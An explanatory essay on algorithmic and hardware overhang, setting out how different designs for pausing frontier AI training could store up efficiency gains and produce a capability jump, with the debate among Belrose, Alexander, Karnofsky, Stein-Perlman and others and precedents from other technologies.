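# Algorithmic overhang during a pause on frontier AI training

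## What a training pause stops and what it leaves running

A pause on frontier AI training is a rule or agreement under which developers stop training AI models above some size for a period. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and most proposals identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. Supporters of a pause want time for safety research, regulation or talks between governments.

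A training pause restricts training runs, but it does not by itself stop people from learning how to train models with less computation. An algorithmic overhang is the stock of efficiency gains that researchers find during a pause and that nobody has yet used in a training run of the largest feasible size. Critics fear that developers would use all these gains at once when the pause ends, causing AI capability to jump suddenly instead of rising gradually as it would have without the pause.

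### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The similar term FLOPS measures hardware speed in operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives typical figures from regulatory proposals of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster of chips. Running at full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a day.

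Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of training compute buys. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, explains it with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method moves the whole curve to the left, so developers reach each level of capability with less compute. The term "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because better training data moves the curve too, and the essay suggests that data may account for most of the recent gains. Developers could keep improving their data during a pause on training, since cleaning a dataset is not a training run.

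Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen starting date. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* makes the same distinction between "physical" and "effective" FLOP. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a year later researchers have made training three times as efficient. The company can now build an equally capable model with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or it can use 10²⁵ FLOP again and get a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods. In the second case, effective compute has tripled even though the chips do the same amount of arithmetic as before.

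The factor of three is only an example, but it is close to the estimates of roughly 3x to 4x a year that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects. Epoch AI compares two real OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and the much later gpt-oss-20b. Both were trained with the same amount of compute, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

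Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. It indicates how soon a developer with fewer chips could reproduce today's best model. It does not directly measure how much the same methods would help in a training run larger than any so far, because the size of a gain can vary with scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* classifies some advances as "compute-dependent", meaning that they help little or even do harm in small models and become useful only in large ones. A single efficiency multiplier is therefore a simplification, though still useful.

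### Two meanings of "overhang"

The idea of an overhang is older than any proposal for a pause. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on a forum for discussing AI and rationality, defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Editors were already revising the entry in October 2012. Its example, from a 2010 report by scientific advisers to the US president, is a benchmark problem in production planning that became about 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

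The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the hardware version of the overhang idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that if plenty of hardware is available once somebody has built a machine of human-level intelligence, a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* (2014). A later instalment, *Superintelligence 27* (2015), summarizes his view that faster hardware progress means a larger overhang and a faster "intelligence explosion", with less opportunity to respond and better chances for small projects, which may care less about safety. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term in the same sense, for a situation in which the hardware for many powerful AI systems exists before the software does, so that as soon as there is one such system there are probably a great many.

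In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one reader doubted that such a reserve of hardware would still exist when developers reached human-level AI, because if extra hardware were cheap and helpful, they would have bought it long before. This objection is reasonable for an overhang that arises by accident, but much weaker for one created by law, because a pause forbids the use that would have drained the reserve.

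In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In September Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing, which Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reviewed the following month. Bostrom had worried about running copies of a finished model, but by then the usual phrase was "compute overhang" and the worry was about training the next model. The review used the term to cover both better training methods and faster, cheaper chips, though its argument relied mostly on the chips. According to the review, a pause might slow algorithmic progress "very slightly" and would not slow hardware progress at all.

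*Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023) reports that the writer's friends gave several definitions of "hardware overhang" when asked. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post dismisses that meaning as useless, and I think its logic is right, because with good enough algorithms very little hardware would be needed, so a claim about "enough" hardware means nothing until someone specifies how good the algorithms are. The post instead proposes that a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

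When discussing pauses, it is clearer to separate hardware overhang from algorithmic overhang. A hardware overhang is computing power that becomes available during a pause but that developers are not allowed to use for large training runs. An algorithmic overhang is the stock of unused efficiency gains. Their effects multiply. If the chips available at the end of a pause allow a run four times as large as the last one before it, and training has become three times as efficient, the first unrestricted run has twelve times the effective compute of that earlier run.

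Controlling chips is very different from controlling algorithmic efficiency gains. Chips sit in buildings, draw power and come from a small number of factories. An efficiency gain may be a few pages of text or a better way to mix training data, and a rival who learns of it can often copy it.

### Four designs of pause

Astral Codex Ten sorts the 2023 pause proposals largely by timing and purpose: a six-month pause starting now, a pause just before AI becomes dangerous, a pause until a regulator is ready, or a pause for as long as possible. For an overhang, what the pause forbids matters more.

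The strictest design forbids all new training of general-purpose models. People can still use existing models, and researchers can still do theory or train narrow systems, such as those for weather forecasting. Chip factories keep producing unless a separate rule stops them. Whether small experiments with language models can continue depends on how small a training run the ban covers, and it would have to cover very small runs to stop them all. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that the experiments behind the original Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 1/250,000 of the compute in a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. Other innovations, such as methods for splitting work across processors, take few operations in total but need many chips at once, so a limit on cluster size would restrict them more than a limit on FLOP.

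A milder design is a compute cap, a legal limit on the compute used to train any single model, set at the size of today's largest runs. Participants in the 2023 debate had something similar in mind, with a ban on models trained with more compute than GPT-4, little or no regulation of smaller ones, and enforcement by monitoring high-performance chips. A cap leaves nearly everything else running, so developers can keep training new models at the cap, experiment at any size below it, sell access to their models and buy more chips. Because the cap applies to each model rather than to a company's total compute, hardware that would have gone into a larger run can go into more experiments.

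A third possibility is a fixed cap well below the frontier. A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would qualify, since GPT-4 probably took about twice that. Developers could no longer test new methods at full scale, but they would keep their chips, small and medium-sized experiments, and older models more capable than any they were still allowed to train. Besides serving customers, the older models could help train new ones through distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which preserved 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the original training compute. Models trained under a low cap would therefore gradually approach the old frontier. With a cap at a hundredth of today's largest run and a 3x gain in training efficiency each year, they would match it in a little over four years.

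The fourth design, a downward-ratcheting cap, is a response to Al Ramiah and colleagues' expectation that innovation will soon make any fixed threshold outdated. Regulators lower the cap over time to offset gains in efficiency, so if training becomes three times as efficient, the cap falls to a third of its previous level. To measure these gains, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that meets regularly and adjusts the threshold when tests show a model reaching a given level of performance with less compute than before. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its FLOP thresholds without full parliamentary approval. As under the other designs, existing models and chip production carry on, but experiments have to fit beneath a cap that keeps falling.

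The same discoveries have different effects under the four pause designs. This example assumes that today's largest run is 100 units, the pause lasts two years, efficiency triples each year under every design, and the supply of chips stays constant.

| Design | Largest new run allowed after two years | Effective compute of that run | Effective compute of the best model in use | Jump when an unrestricted run follows |
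|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new general-purpose training | none | none | 100 (a model from before the pause) | 9x |
| Cap at today's largest run | 100 | 900 | 900 | none |
| Fixed cap at a hundredth of that | 1 | 9 | 100 (a model from before the pause) | 9x |
| Cap that starts at 100 and falls to a third each year | about 11 | 100 | 100 | 9x |

In this example, a cap at today's level leaves no efficiency gains unused because developers apply each one as it arrives, so capability keeps rising throughout the pause. If the chip supply grew enough during the pause to allow a training run four times as large, lifting the cap would add a factor of four, all from hardware. Under the other three designs, the best available model does not improve, and efficiency gains accumulate unused until the pause ends.

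The nine-fold jump is an illustration, not a forecast. The assumption that efficiency would grow equally fast under a total stop and a generous cap is surely wrong, though it is hard to say by how much. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues only that hardware limits may slow progress without preventing all the gains from better algorithms.

None of the four designs forbids efficiency research as such, but an agreement can ban it separately. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, includes rules on restricted research, meaning research that an agreement monitors or bans because it would raise AI capability or help somebody defeat verification.

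### Lifting and breakout

Algorithmic gains that build up during a pause have no effect until somebody uses them in a large training run, so the size of the overhang matters only if somebody lifts or breaks the pause.

A pause ends lawfully when the authorities lift it or it expires. Every developer may then start a large training run at about the same time. If the date is known in advance, companies can have their chips, data and code ready. In Astral Codex Ten's scenario, a six-month pause ends this way, with all the companies rushing to build on half a year of accumulated progress.

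Breakout is one party's open or secret return to large training runs while others still observe the pause. Only that party gets the jump in capability. It can use methods published by researchers elsewhere on its own chips, so it need not have made the discoveries itself. The algorithmic gains that make its run more powerful also let it train a given model with a smaller run, which is easier to hide. After a nine-fold improvement, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴, or a ninth of the chips for the same number of days.

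## The case that a pause stores up a sudden jump

People who raise the overhang objection usually accept that a pause would delay more capable AI. What worries them is how the delay ends.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, summarized this argument in his review of the 2023 debate. He thought algorithmic progress would barely slow during a pause, although researchers would have fewer big models on which to test new methods. When progress is gradual, developers can debug relatively simple systems before they build stronger ones. After a pause, they would suddenly face a system far more powerful than any before it. A pause that only replaces gradual progress with sudden progress is therefore counterproductive. Alexander was criticizing the simple six-month pause requested in the Future of Life Institute's letter, though he counted the extra time for alignment research (work on making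 AI systems do what their developers intend) as a real benefit.

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. While the pause holds, researchers keep finding ways to train the same capability with less compute. In the hardware version, chips keep getting cheaper or more plentiful.
2. The pause keeps developers from putting these gains into their most capable models.
3. The pause ends, because the authorities lift it or because somebody breaks out of it.
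4. Developers then use the stored gains at once, or at least much faster than they would have used them without a pause.
5. A large rise in capability is more dangerous when it comes suddenly than when it takes years.

Critics draw conclusions of different strength from this. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023, separates the claim that a pause does more harm than good from the weaker claim that it helps less than people expect. The five premises are enough for the weaker claim, but the stronger one also requires the judgement that the danger added at the end outweighs whatever people achieve with the extra time.

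### Less time to correct failures

The fullest defence of the fifth premise is in Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), an essay from the same debate. Belrose starts by observing that people almost never get a complex system exactly right on the first try. Developers make AI safer by repeatedly evaluating how a system behaves, choosing a correction when they notice a problem, and applying it. A sudden rise in capability leaves less time for every step. It may also leave nobody able to apply corrections, if the new system is much smarter than its developers and all the older AIs they trust. When progress is gradual, each system is only modestly more powerful than the one before, so developers can use well-tested older models to help align the new one.

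In the previous section's example, the best model has 100 units of effective compute and efficiency triples each year. Without a pause, developers releasing a new model every six months would reach roughly 173, 300, 520 and 900 units over two years, with each model about 1.7 times its predecessor. If a two-year pause blocks these releases, developers can go straight from 100 units to 900 with their first model afterwards. A dangerous behaviour that would have appeared at 300 units, in a system that developers could still study and correct, would instead first appear at 900, along with everything else that is new at that level.

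Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden rises of this kind. She also treats suddenness as a matter of degree, so a jump doesn't have to be enormous to add risk. She can cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in support of this premise, though they disagree with her about nearly everything else. They think advanced AI is so dangerous largely because developers may get only one attempt at the first system that matters. But they draw the opposite conclusion and want a global ban, which would also cover research into better algorithms and so, in effect, make the first premise false.

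The fifth premise is more contentious than this agreement suggests, because a pause both adds and removes time. In the example, alignment researchers get two extra years with the 100-unit model but lose the months they would have spent with the three models in between. Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much they can learn only from stronger models. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* says that people who worry about AI risk but oppose a pause tend to do so because they think alignment research would stall without increasingly powerful models.

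Belrose expects a pause to bring back a "winter" in alignment research like the one before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory and toy problems. In her view, they achieved very little and left behind some misleading ideas. But this is only one episode, and the comparison is loose because researchers in a pause would still have the models that already exist. In 2023 that meant GPT-4, and today it means much stronger systems.

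The lost time also matters outside laboratories. Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) includes a social version of the argument, in which a pause denies the world the chance to learn from weaker AI systems and adapt to living with them. Schools, courts, banks and security agencies would encounter the 900-unit model without any experience of the 300-unit one.

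### Chips, algorithms or both

Belrose's overhang comes entirely from hardware. She assumed that governments would restrict AI software but leave chip research alone, because GPUs, the chips behind most AI training, are also used in consumer electronics and scientific computing. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued, AI systems would be at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Cheaper computation lets existing models generate and check more ideas before answering, so developers would use part of this gain during the pause, but the rest would go unused until new training runs began.

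Belrose also argues in the same essay that progress is gradual by default, because capability grows as a power law in training compute, with sharply diminishing returns. If so, a sixteenfold rise in compute after a ten-year pause would produce a noticeable jump, but perhaps one far short of the runaway progress she fears.

Efficiency gains would accumulate much faster than Belrose's chip gains if researchers kept finding them. Over two years, her chip trend gives a factor of about 1.7, while training that becomes three times as efficient each year gives a factor of 9. (A hardware overhang can exceed the price trend, because companies also buy more chips.) Efficiency gains are also easier to use, because nobody has to build a factory or a data centre first. The objection is therefore potentially stronger for algorithms than for chips, which Belrose based it on. It is also less certain, because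 a ban on training may slow the search for better training methods, while chipmakers have many customers who don't train AI models.

Anton Leicht's *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (2024) extends the idea to plateaus that no government ordered, which might happen because investors lose patience or because language models turn out to be the wrong approach for some important tasks. During a plateau, computing power keeps getting cheaper, and countries keep adding energy supply and skilled workers. When progress resumes, it can draw on all of these. Leicht asks readers to imagine that developers had invented today's language models when computing was 100 times more cost-efficient, which would have left far less time to assess and regulate them.

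Leicht also describes an adoption overhang. The weaknesses of early language models did little harm because few people depended on them. A new generation that arrives after a plateau can spread quickly through products and workplaces that already use AI, so its early faults would hurt more people. This could also happen after a pause, since none of the usual pause designs stops companies from selling existing models.

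Leicht's argument offers little support for an algorithmic overhang. During a technical plateau, researchers are failing to find useful new methods, so few can accumulate, and Leicht mentions algorithmic efficiency mainly as something that might end the lull. A pause, by contrast, can block the use of methods that work. Leicht's piece is also a scenario and includes no measured case of a plateau that ended in an explosive rise.

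Bostrom imagines a pause on AI development during which hardware and algorithms both keep improving, followed by a "massive compute and/or algorithm overhang" and explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress would have been. This is one of fourteen ways he lists in which a pause could backfire, and he gives no figure for its size or likelihood. His paper shows that a prominent theorist takes the algorithmic version seriously, but it adds no evidence that the gains would accumulate.

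The table sets out what each writer thinks would build up.

| Writer | What holds AI back | Algorithmic gains that build up | Other gains that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | A six-month pause | Almost the normal amount | Faster, cheaper chips |
| Belrose | A long pause in some Western countries | None counted | Faster, cheaper chips |
| Leicht | A commercial or technical plateau | None counted | Computing power, energy, talent, users |
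| Bostrom | A pause on AI development | Yes, no amount given | Computing power |

### When only the largest runs stop

Some people who worry about overhang want a more complete pause. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if everyone shared his views, the world would stop making general improvements in AI capability, stop pursuing algorithmic innovations that could contribute significantly to them, and stop building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs. Little overhang would build up during such a pause. (Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

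Karnofsky feared that a campaign for this pause might instead produce a partial one. Governments might ban large training runs for a while without restricting algorithms, hardware or post-training improvements (ways to get more out of a finished model without another expensive training run). He thought the end of such a ban might bring "extraordinarily fast progress" and a more intense international race. The ban might also end badly if somebody found a method of scaling that its wording did not cover, if governments accepted safety measures that looked good but were inadequate, or if the public decided that the pause's supporters had raised a false alarm.

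Even so, Karnofsky thought a US moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support, whether or not it slowed algorithms or hardware. He thought a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next administration would probably overturn. He held both opinions with little confidence. A fragile pause is also worse under the overhang argument, because it is likely to end abruptly and before anyone has used the time well.

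In the discussion under *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, one commenter agreed that a thorough pause on AI research would leave only hardware to improve, but called such a pause unrealistic. If only the largest training runs stopped and all other research continued, the commenter expected "90% of the problem with overhang" to remain. Existing language models are worth a lot of money, so companies would still pay for research. New companies could also catch up with the leaders during the pause, so more companies would be ready to compete when it ended.

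Another commenter there estimated the jump after a three-year cap on the largest runs. Three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, would give a factor of 64. The commenter assumed another factor of 64 from algorithms, reasoning that they have historically improved faster than hardware. Spending on the largest run would double each year, for a factor of 8. The product is about 32,000.

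That total is far too high for the policy in question. The hardware figure is the least plausible, since the price trend Belrose cites gives a factor of about 2.3 over three years. The algorithmic figure amounts to a fourfold gain each year, which is at the top of the usual estimates. More importantly, it should not be in the product if the cap sits at the level of today's largest runs, because developers would then use each new method as it arrived, as the previous section showed. Without the algorithmic gains, the commenter's figures give a 512-fold jump when the cap ends, or about 18-fold if Belrose's trend replaces the hardware figure. A small part of the algorithmic gain would still build up, because some methods help only in runs larger than the cap allows.

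The same reasoning weakens the 90% estimate. The first two premises of the objection are in tension, because the more freely developers can train models, the more efficiency gains they find but the fewer they leave unused. A cap at today's level allows plenty of research but stores up little apart from hardware. A ban on all new general-purpose training would store up everything researchers discovered, but they might discover much less because they could run so few experiments. The objection is strongest against designs in between, such as a fixed cap well below the frontier or a cap that regulators keep lowering. These designs hold the best models at or near their old level but still allow many experiments.

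### How long the pause lasts and who ends it

In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett discussed a pause with no fixed end and argued that the effect of an overhang grows with the length of the pause. If training became three times as efficient every year, the stored gain would be about 1.7x after six months, 9x after two years and 243x after five. On these numbers, the algorithmic objection to a six-month pause is weak, because 1.7x is the size of one ordinary step in the earlier example. The objection to a pause of several years is much stronger.

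Barnett argued that because the jump is foreseeable, a government may be afraid to lift the pause and extend it instead, which would make the eventual jump larger. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of his view, an indefinite pause would either collapse and release the overhang disastrously, or need increasingly draconian international pressure to survive.

A very long pause might also fail without anybody lifting it. Alexander points out that if training methods keep improving, people will eventually be able to train cutting-edge models on laptops, even if that takes decades. Bostrom mentions a more extreme version, in which the pause holds until consumer hardware can run superintelligence and nobody can control its use. Algorithmic progress would then have made the pause unenforceable, as well as making the first models after it more capable.

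The premise that developers would use their gains at once depends on competition. A company at 100 units could technically train the 300-unit model before the 900-unit one, using a third of the compute, and test it for six months. But it would risk falling behind a rival that went straight to 900. Belrose adds political reasons to expect haste. Countries outside the pause would be catching up, which would limit how long it could last, and the debate over when to lift the pause might turn into a culture war that has little to do with the state of safety research.

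She doubts that lifting the pause gradually would fully solve the problem, because the hardware legally available for training would still improve faster than without a pause. If a two-year pause is followed by a two-year phase-out that ends at the level expected without a pause, developers go through four years of growth in two. This is twice the usual speed, but much more gradual than taking on all the growth in one training run.

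The danger also depends on when the pause happens. Alexander describes a "surgical" pause just before AI becomes dangerous, when alignment researchers have the most advanced models to work with. A jump at that point could carry the next model well into dangerous capability, whereas the same jump from a weak model might be harmless. Bostrom still prefers late pauses because he expects safety work to advance fastest once researchers can examine the real system.

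He thinks a relatively attractive way to pause is for a developer with a lead to slow down alone until a competitor catches up. Such a pause would store up very little unused progress, since the leader is only a few months ahead. Competitors also keep putting new methods into their own models, so the rest of the world still sees gradual improvement. If efficiency triples each year, three months of unused progress comes to a factor of 1.3.

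### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on frontier AI. By late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could restrain the pace, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

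Several critics objected to Anthropic's proposal on grounds other than overhang. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that a pause was "literally impossible" and that he doubted Anthropic meant its proposal as a genuine call to slow down. The Internet Governance Project, in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), pointed to its own research disputing that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful AI. An analyst named Enderle came closer to the overhang argument when he told SiliconANGLE (2026) that governments would find it far harder to track algorithmic research and scattered computing resources than nuclear facilities. If he is right, a pause agreement could not easily stop efficiency gains from accumulating, which supports the first premise. However, his concern was that a pause would be hard to enforce, which is different from the concern that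 an enforced pause would end in a sudden jump.

The LessWrong post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes slowing development until as much progress as 2025 saw takes five to ten years, and keeping that pace until developers build superintelligence. There would be no date on which restrictions lift, and models would keep improving, so researchers and the public would encounter the intermediate systems that a pause would skip. The slowdown would avoid an overhang only if it slowed both research and training. If it limited large training runs while efficiency research continued at full speed, unused gains would still accumulate, and the first developer to abandon the arrangement could use all of them.

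## The case that the jump would be small or worth accepting

Few defenders of a pause deny that some unused algorithmic gains would accumulate. Some expect these gains to be small, because a pause would also slow the research that produces them. Others think even a sizeable jump in capabilities can be worth accepting for the extra time.

### What else a pause takes away

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues, as a rule of thumb, that slowing AI down is the main effect of a pause and the overhang is a side effect, so anyone who thinks the side effect is larger should have to show it. The post then illustrates the critics' view with a capability scale from 0 to 10. Without a pause, developers gain one point per time step, while with a pause they stay at 0 for nine steps and gain all ten points in the tenth.

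According to the post, the jump would probably be smaller than the full ten points. Developers advance the frontier with hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, which includes teams of very able people in one place and tools for managing large training runs. A pause would reduce demand for all of these, so companies would invest less in research and chip production, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of the missing steps also have to happen in sequence, so working through them after a pause might take nearly as long as it would have without one.

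Zach Stein-Perlman describes more of these feedback loops in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023). AI tools speed up research. Products earn revenue that pays for the next model, success attracts investors and researchers, and conversations with chatbots provide training data. Developers also learn by doing, so a company's 10²⁸ FLOP training run would go better if it had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier, though Stein-Perlman doesn't know how much better. In the opposite direction, frightening capabilities may lead governments or companies to hold AI back. He thinks the loops favour progress on balance, which makes AI less likely to catch up fully after a pause.

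Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) formalise the idea in a model where investment in compute spills over into better algorithms. They measure progress by time horizon, which the research organisation METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete about half the time. They derive that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute, given that both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, if compute grew half as fast, time horizons would too.

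This supports the reply only modestly. The spillover is an assumption of the model, and two trends that rose steadily together cannot show which drove the other. Whitfill and colleagues call their experimental evidence limited. Their result also concerns a slowdown in compute, which a cap on the largest training runs might not cause, since companies could still buy chips for experiments and for serving customers.

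Several commenters on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* similarly argued that chipmakers would keep their other customers, that demand for running existing models would keep growing, and that companies' existing commitments might delay cuts to hardware research for a few years. One thought a pause would discourage people from entering the field only if it lasted at least five years and the whole world expected it to continue. The commenter who expected 90% of the overhang problem to survive a cap on the largest runs also assumed that this demand and research would continue. Another noted that hobbyists do much of the work on making language models run faster on their own devices. That work would certainly continue under a cap, although a model that runs faster is not necessarily cheaper to train.

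The post counts the 2023 chip shortage as strong evidence against a sudden jump, because manufacturers who were cautious during a boom would be even more cautious if their largest customers cut back. A commenter replied that the shortage might only reflect physical limits on how fast anyone can build factories. The dispute matters little for algorithms, since scarce chips only give researchers more reason to look for better training methods.

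Anton Leicht, who opposes a pause, accepts much of this reply. Responding to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a LessWrong post criticising his views, he writes that today's financial and corporate infrastructure would probably not survive a pause, because the market depends heavily on building more data centres. AI developers would be set back substantially, and some of their computing power would go to other uses. But he expects many of them to keep pursuing advanced AI by other methods, perhaps ones that enforcers would not notice. If so, fewer improvements to language models might build up during a pause, and more progress on unfamiliar systems. A commenter under *Against “argument from overhang risk”* worried about the same shift, because current language models follow instructions and reason in fairly readable language, and their replacements might not.

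The reply is strongest when the pause is long and strict and investors expect it to last. It is much weaker under a fixed cap somewhat below the frontier, because developers would keep their revenue and most of their staff.

### Two models of recovery

Stein-Perlman reduces the disagreement to two simple models. In one, progress resumes at its old rate when a pause ends, so a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind. In the other, developers return to an underlying curve and soon have the AI systems they would have had without the pause.

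The table applies both models to the earlier example, in which the best model starts at 100 units of effective compute and efficiency triples each year. Developers train no new general-purpose models for two years. The last column adds a middle case in which they recover one of the two lost years at once.

| Time since the pause began | No pause | Old rate resumes | Return to the old curve | One lost year recovered |
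|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 years, just after the pause ends | 900 | 100 | 900 | 300 |
| 3 years | 2,700 | 300 | 2,700 | 900 |
| 4 years | 8,100 | 900 | 8,100 | 2,700 |
| Jump when the pause ends | none | none | 9x | 3x |
| Lasting delay | none | 2 years | none | 1 year |

Any lost progress that developers recover in a jump after the pause shortens the lasting delay by the same amount. A critic who expects them to recover all of it therefore can't also accept that the pause delayed anything beyond its own end, and a supporter who claims the full delay can't also admit a large jump. Stein-Perlman thinks the answer lies somewhere between these extremes but doesn't know where. A commenter under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* also expected a mixture, with powerful AI arriving later but after a shorter "crunch time", the last stretch before it arrives.

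Opponents of a one-sided pause often argue that a leading company or country would lose its lead, which is true if progress resumes at the old rate without catching up. If developers return to the old curve, the leader regains its position soon after resuming, unless a rival has done something decisive in the meantime. Fears of a permanent loss of position and of a full rebound therefore rest on incompatible models of progress.

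Stein-Perlman suggests choosing between them by asking how much weaker than GPT-4 the result would have been if a company had done a training run of that size in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, compute was nearly all that mattered, and chips that accumulate during a pause could produce a large jump. If it would have been much weaker, developers learned a great deal after 2018. That would make a hardware overhang less worrying and an algorithmic one potentially more worrying, because the jump would depend mainly on whether developers could keep learning during a pause.

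The risk from an overhang depends on how quickly developers use it up, as well as on its size. Many people who oppose a pause think that most useful alignment research will happen in the last year or two before superintelligence, when models are strongest. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that if developers need two years to use up the stored gains, researchers get about as much time with those models as they would have had without a pause. Researchers would lose a lot of that time only if developers took a year or less, which the post considers unlikely.

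A sudden jump after a pause is unlikely to come from chips, but somewhat more likely to come from algorithmic gains. A developer who already has the code and the data can put many new methods into a single training run, which may take only a few months. The main obstacle is that researchers would have tested the methods only in small models. Some would fail at full scale, and careful developers would do several runs of increasing size to find out which. A company in a race might skip some of those runs.

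### Precedents in other technologies

If pauses usually ended in a rebound, other industries should provide examples. Jeffrey Heninger looked for them in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* and summarized his answer as "No."

He used the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and production over time, and AI Impacts' own study of 21 cases of sudden technological progress. He examined several hundred graphs for a clear trend followed by a pause and then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs, such as engines or steel, had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

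Heninger's closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, and apart from a record in 1947 it did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. Once somebody put one in a car, the record rose very fast for two years, but it did not quite reach the old trend line before stalling again. Heninger adds that few people put much money into land speed records, and that in a more important field somebody might have used the new technology sooner.

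Fibre-optic cables better fit the pattern of a pause followed by a jump, but their progress paused for a technical reason, not because of an outside ban. The fourth generation of the technology needed three changes at once, whereas most earlier generations had needed one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts without an outside ban, as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another.

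The end of Prohibition in the United States could have brought a sudden, large drop in the cost of making alcohol, because American industry became more efficient between 1920 and 1933 and other countries went on making alcohol. Heninger could not find comparable price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

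He also discusses nuclear power, where stricter safety rules reversed a fall in construction costs in the 1960s. Supporters hope that lighter regulation would cut costs by a factor of ten, back to the old level, but nobody expects the millionfold drop that extending the old trend to the present would imply. One reader objected that nuclear power does have an overhang of designs, since engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that the industry has mostly not built. But much of the workforce and supply chain is gone, so the reader expected growth to be slow at first and faster later. AI companies that kept selling and running their existing models during a pause would come out of it in better shape than the nuclear industry.

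Heninger offers several explanations for the missing rebounds. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), and strict guidelines replaced it after a conference at Asilomar the following year. Scientists have since relaxed some of them, but the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A ban also reduces the excitement that attracts money and talent to a new field. Investors may come back quickly, but people who have changed careers take longer. Inputs may also stop improving if a ban removes their biggest customer. Racing cars are a negligible part of the market for jet engines, whereas AI is one of the main markets for GPUs.

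A possible exception came up after he published the survey. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the battleships of the main naval powers, and the system of limits collapsed in 1936. During those years, engineers greatly improved naval aircraft and the methods for flying them from ships. The US carrier fleet then grew about eightfold during World War II, from 7.3 to 61.2 carriers, by one reader's count that treats a small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one. Total US naval tonnage rose nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945.

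Heninger found that tonnage data seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. A naval blogger called Bean then convinced him not to trust the data. It mixed warships with support vessels, and ships in service with ships in reserve, and seemed wrong by a factor of ten in places. Heninger also thought that tonnage mostly reflects how much of its income a country spends on its navy. The United States would have built many ships in 1942 with or without an earlier treaty, because it was at war.

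The treaty years are still the nearest parallel to an algorithmic overhang, because American designers responded to the tonnage limits by getting better performance out of each ton. The limits are like a compute cap, and performance per ton is like algorithmic efficiency. But tonnage figures cannot show whether those improvements led to a jump, because tonnage measures a ship's size, not how well it fights.

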